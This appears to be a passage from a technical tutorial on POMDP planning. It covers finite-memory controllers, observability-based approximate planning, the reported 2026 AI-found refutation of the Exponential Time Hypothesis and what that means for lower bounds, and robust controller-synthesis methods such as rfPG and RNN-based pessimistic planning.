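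Bovy and colleagues show that, for one known model, some deterministic controller is optimal among time-dependent controllers of the same size. They treat the memory state as a visible part of the environment and the choice of the next memory state as part of the action. This turns the controller into a policy that depends only on the step and the latest observation, and such a policy gains nothing from randomising, as explained earlier. Deciding whether a controller of a given size can reach a given value is NP-complete, and the controller itself is a short proof that it can. Limiting the memory reduces the complexity from PSPACE to NP, but the best small controller may be much worse than the best policy.

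Some loss is probably unavoidable in general. Golowich and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a description of even quasi-polynomial length, meaning a length that grows like K^(c · log K) for an input of size K. This is faster than any fixed power of K but much slower than 2^K. A small controller can be near-optimal for every problem in a class only if the class has some helpful structure.

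### When old observations fade

The structure that Golowich and colleagues use is *observability*. A POMDP is γ-observable (this γ is not the discount factor) if any two beliefs b and b′ satisfy

‖predicted observations under b − predicted observations under b′‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. While the planner listens in the tiger problem, γ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise gives γ = 1/2. The condition doesn't restrict the transitions at all, which is useful because an engineer can often install a better sensor but can't change how the environment behaves.

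γ can be 0 even when every pair of states looks different. Suppose the hidden state is two bits, and the sensor shows one of them at random, along with its position. Any two states then produce clearly different distributions over observations. But a belief split evenly between 00 and 11 gives the same distribution as a belief split evenly between 01 and 10, so γ is 0.

Under observability, the influence of old observations fades. Suppose one planner has heard "left" twice and has a belief of 0.97, while another has forgotten both sounds and starts again from 0.5. As both hear the same new sounds, their beliefs tend to converge.

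| New sounds | Average gap between the two beliefs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.014 |

The gap stays large only if the new sounds cancel out, and this becomes less likely as the planner hears more of them.

The proof that this happens in every observable POMDP measures the gap with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

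1. An action changes both beliefs through the same transition probabilities, which can't increase the divergence.
2. An observation reduces the divergence on average, by exactly the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions of that observation.
3. If the beliefs differ, observability forces their predictions to differ too, so the average reduction is positive.

These steps alone give only a slow decline. Golowich and colleagues get an exponential decline by tracking the square root of the divergence, which falls quickly on average even when the divergence itself mostly fluctuates.

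Their planner uses this as follows.

1. For each step and each possible window, compute an approximate belief. Start from a uniform belief k steps ago and update it with the actions and observations in the window. (Near the start of a run, the window covers the whole history and the belief is exact.)
2. Work backwards from the last step with the usual Bellman equation, using windows in place of histories. After each action and observation, drop the oldest pair from the window and add the new one.
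3. When acting, take the best action for the current window.

The recursion works again because the approximate belief depends only on the window and not on the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the planner loses at most 2H² times the average distance between the true and approximate beliefs. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 over 100 steps, that distance must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. Because the fading is exponential, each tenfold reduction in the distance adds the same number of steps to the window. If the distance fell only in proportion to 1/k, the window would have to be longer than the 100-step run.

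The required window length k grows in proportion to log(|S|H/ε), where ε is the permitted loss, and the table has (|A| · |Z|)^k entries for each step, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. For 100 states, 100 steps and a loss of 0.1, the natural logarithm is about 11.5. If the window length were exactly this value, rounded up to 12, a problem with three actions and two observations would have 6¹², or about 2 billion, windows, compared with 6¹⁰⁰ full histories.

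The proofs need much longer windows than the example above. For a hearing accuracy of 85%, the simpler of the two needs about 780,000 sounds to guarantee an average distance of 0.034, while eight were enough in the example. The theorem therefore explains why short windows can work, but an engineer would have to find the right length by experiment.

Observability usually fails when the planner doesn't know the model. If the planner has a prior over models, the true model becomes part of the hidden state, and γ can be positive only if there are at least as many observations as hidden states. The microphone that may be wired backwards has four combinations of tiger and wiring but only two sounds, so its γ is zero. Evidence about a fixed model also stays relevant forever. A drone with a short window can be no surer that its blade is dented than its last few steps allow, even after drifting for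 an hour.

### A lower bound that lost its assumption

Golowich and colleagues also proved that no planner could be much faster than theirs, assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. This is the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. In 3-SAT, each clause of a formula contains three variables or their negations, and the problem is to decide whether the formula can be true.

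The proof turns a formula into an observable POMDP by hiding a random clause from the planner, as in the earlier PSPACE proof, but with four changes.

1. The planner goes through many independent trials, each with a new hidden clause.
2. The planner sets all the variables itself, in blocks of about √n per action.
3. At each step, a sensor shows the full state with probability γ and a random state otherwise.
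4. The planner earns 1 at the end if its values satisfied the hidden clause in every trial, and 0 otherwise.

If some assignment makes the formula true, the planner can use it every time and earn 1. If no assignment does, the planner can succeed only by learning which clause it has to satisfy. For 100 variables and γ = 1/2, a trial takes about 14 steps, and in about one trial in 16,000 the sensor shows nothing useful at any step. The planner then has at least a 1/m chance of failing, where m is the number of clauses, so with enough trials it is almost certain to fail at least once.

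For a fixed γ, the size K of this POMDP is about 2^√n, ignoring constants, so K^(log K) is about 2ⁿ. A planner much faster than K^(log K) would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n).

In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms that do this, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced one on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. Both results come with computer-checked proofs. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

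2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The theorem of Golowich and colleagues is still correct, but it proves only that a much faster planner would refute the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis is false, the theorem no longer rules out such a planner. It doesn't provide one either. The construction turns 3-SAT problems into planning problems, not the reverse, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't speed up planning. Fortnow notes more generally that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

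The construction also remains useful, because a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(√n), far faster than the new algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). If this holds for some c above 1/2, polynomial-time planning is still impossible, and the running time must grow at least roughly like K^((log K)^(2c − 1)). With c = 0.9, the exponent would be (log K)^0.8 instead of log K. If it holds only for c up to 1/2, the construction does not rule out polynomial-time planning. Nobody has proved the weaker hypothesis for any c.

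The refutation does not affect planners in practice. Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Several models and too little memory

With several models and no prior, limited memory causes a different difficulty, which the earlier lock with two buttons illustrates. The code is again AA or BB, but now the planner earns 1 for opening the lock if the code is AA and 2 if it is BB. A planner that knows which press it is making, but can't remember the other one, presses A with probability p₁ the first time and p₂ the second. Its expected rewards are

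- p₁ · p₂ if the code is AA,
- 2 · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) if the code is BB.

The best guarantee is about 0.343, reached at p₁ = p₂ = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. A planner with two memory states can guarantee 2/3 by drawing AA with probability 2/3 or BB with probability 1/3 before the start and remembering the draw.

When the planner has memory, its rewards are weighted averages, and a linear program finds the best weights. Without memory, the rewards contain products of probabilities, with one factor for each step, and the best probabilities may be irrational. With one model, we can prove that a controller reaches a given value by writing the controller down. With an uncertain model, this may not work in larger problems, because the best probabilities may be solutions of a big system of polynomial equations, and nobody knows a short way to write all such solutions exactly.

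This is why Bovy and colleagues (2026) place the problem in another class, the *existential theory of the reals*. It contains the questions that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class includes NP and lies inside PSPACE. For finite horizons, they prove these results for finding the best time-dependent controller of a given size:

| Problem | One model | Several models |
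|---|---|---|
| Any POMDP | NP-complete | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Blind, with at least as many memory states as models | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Blind, with memory states guaranteed only for a fixed fraction of the models, such as 99% | NP-complete | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

This happens because a policy without memory can't coordinate its random choices at different steps. Bovy and colleagues treat each step as a separate player on a team. The players share a goal, but each one tosses its own coin and can't see the others'. On the lock, a different player makes each press, and they succeed only if they happen to choose the same letter. Finding the best strategy for such a team against an opponent was already known to be complete for the existential theory of the reals.

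This explains the threshold for blind problems. As explained earlier, with n models, some optimal policy is a mixture of n fixed action sequences. A controller with n memory states can draw one of these sequences at the start and record in memory which one it drew. The memory limit then has no effect, so the problem becomes the ordinary blind one, which is in NP. Planning is therefore easier when the controller has more memory.

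When the planner receives observations, n memory states may not be enough, because it may need them to remember what it observed. Suppose a light flashes red or green between the two presses, and the planner loses heavily unless it names the colour at the end. A planner with two memory states needs both to remember the colour, so it forgets its first press and must again choose the two presses independently. Bovy and colleagues prove that the general problem stays complete for the existential theory of the reals even with as many memory states as models. They leave open whether some larger amount of memory would put the problem in NP.

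### Improving a controller against its worst model

A practical method can return a good controller with a known guarantee, even though the controller may not be optimal. rfPG, the algorithm in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, takes a finite list of models and a fixed number of memory states, and alternates between two steps.

1. *Evaluation.* Find the model in the list where the current controller does worst, and its value there.
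2. *Improvement.* Compute how that value would change if each probability in the action and update rules changed slightly, and move all of them a little in the direction that raises it.

The controller learns what to remember and how to act at the same time, because the improvement step changes both rules.

A building with 17 doors that may each be open or locked has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible maps. That is too many to check one by one, but most of these maps are the same in most places. rfPG groups models that share transitions and rewards, builds one compact description of the whole list, and uses formal verification to find the worst model in it. This lets it handle lists of more than 100,000 models.

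In one small test, a robot has to cross a grid to reach an exit while a wind sometimes pushes it south. An obstacle is in one of three places, and the robot can tell only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. The penalty for hitting the obstacle is 100. Three controllers, each optimised for one of the places, all hit the obstacle at least once on average when it was in one of the other places. rfPG found a controller with two memory states that uses them to work out where the obstacle is, and moves up at least twice to allow for the wind. Wherever the obstacle is, this controller's expected loss is no more than that of a 2% chance of hitting it once. In larger tests, rfPG's controllers did better than several baselines, both in the worst case and on models that rfPG hadn't used for the optimisation.

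Because the evaluation step is exact, the controller's guarantee holds for every model in the list, as long as the true model doesn't change during the run. But rfPG can't show that the controller is the best of its size, and its progress isn't steady. On the lock with rewards of 1 and 2, suppose a controller with no memory presses A with the same probability p both times.

| Round | p | Reward if the code is AA | Reward if the code is BB | Guarantee |
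|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With a step size of 0.1, p first rises, which improves performance on AA, then falls too far when BB becomes the worst case. rfPG therefore shrinks its step size over time and returns the best controller it has found, not the last one.

The method can also get stuck at a poor starting point. At p = 1, the planner always presses A and guarantees 0. Pressing B slightly more often barely helps, because both presses must change to produce BB, so the slope there is zero. rfPG never sets a probability to exactly 0 or 1, but it would improve very slowly near p = 1.

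### Controllers from recurrent networks

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* deals with ranges of probabilities instead of a list of models. It alternates between finding a model on which the current controller does badly and computing a new controller for that model. It computes each controller with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers as its memory.

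1. Compute an approximate belief-based policy for the model and simulate many runs with it.
2. Train the network to choose the same actions from the history alone.
3. Group similar memory vectors together. Each group becomes one memory state of a finite-state controller.

Turning the network into a controller makes it possible to compute the controller's value under the worst probabilities in the ranges. A network's memory can take a practically unlimited number of values, but a controller with a few dozen memory states gives a system of equations that a program can solve. That value is guaranteed for the controller, even if the grouping in step 3 lost information held in the network's memory.

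The evaluation lets nature choose different probabilities for different memory states, so the controller may perform better than its evaluation if the true probabilities stay fixed. On four benchmark problems, including the earlier aircraft and grid problems, the method found policies with better worst-case performance than simpler approaches did, and it was competitive with an existing solver for robust POMDPs.

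Like rfPG, this method gives a lower bound but no upper bound, so a planner can't tell whether a better controller exists. For a handful of models, the planner could use the upper bound from AB-HSVI to measure how far the controller is from optimal. With 100,000 models, AB-HSVI is far too slow, and the planner can only compare the controller with those found by other methods.
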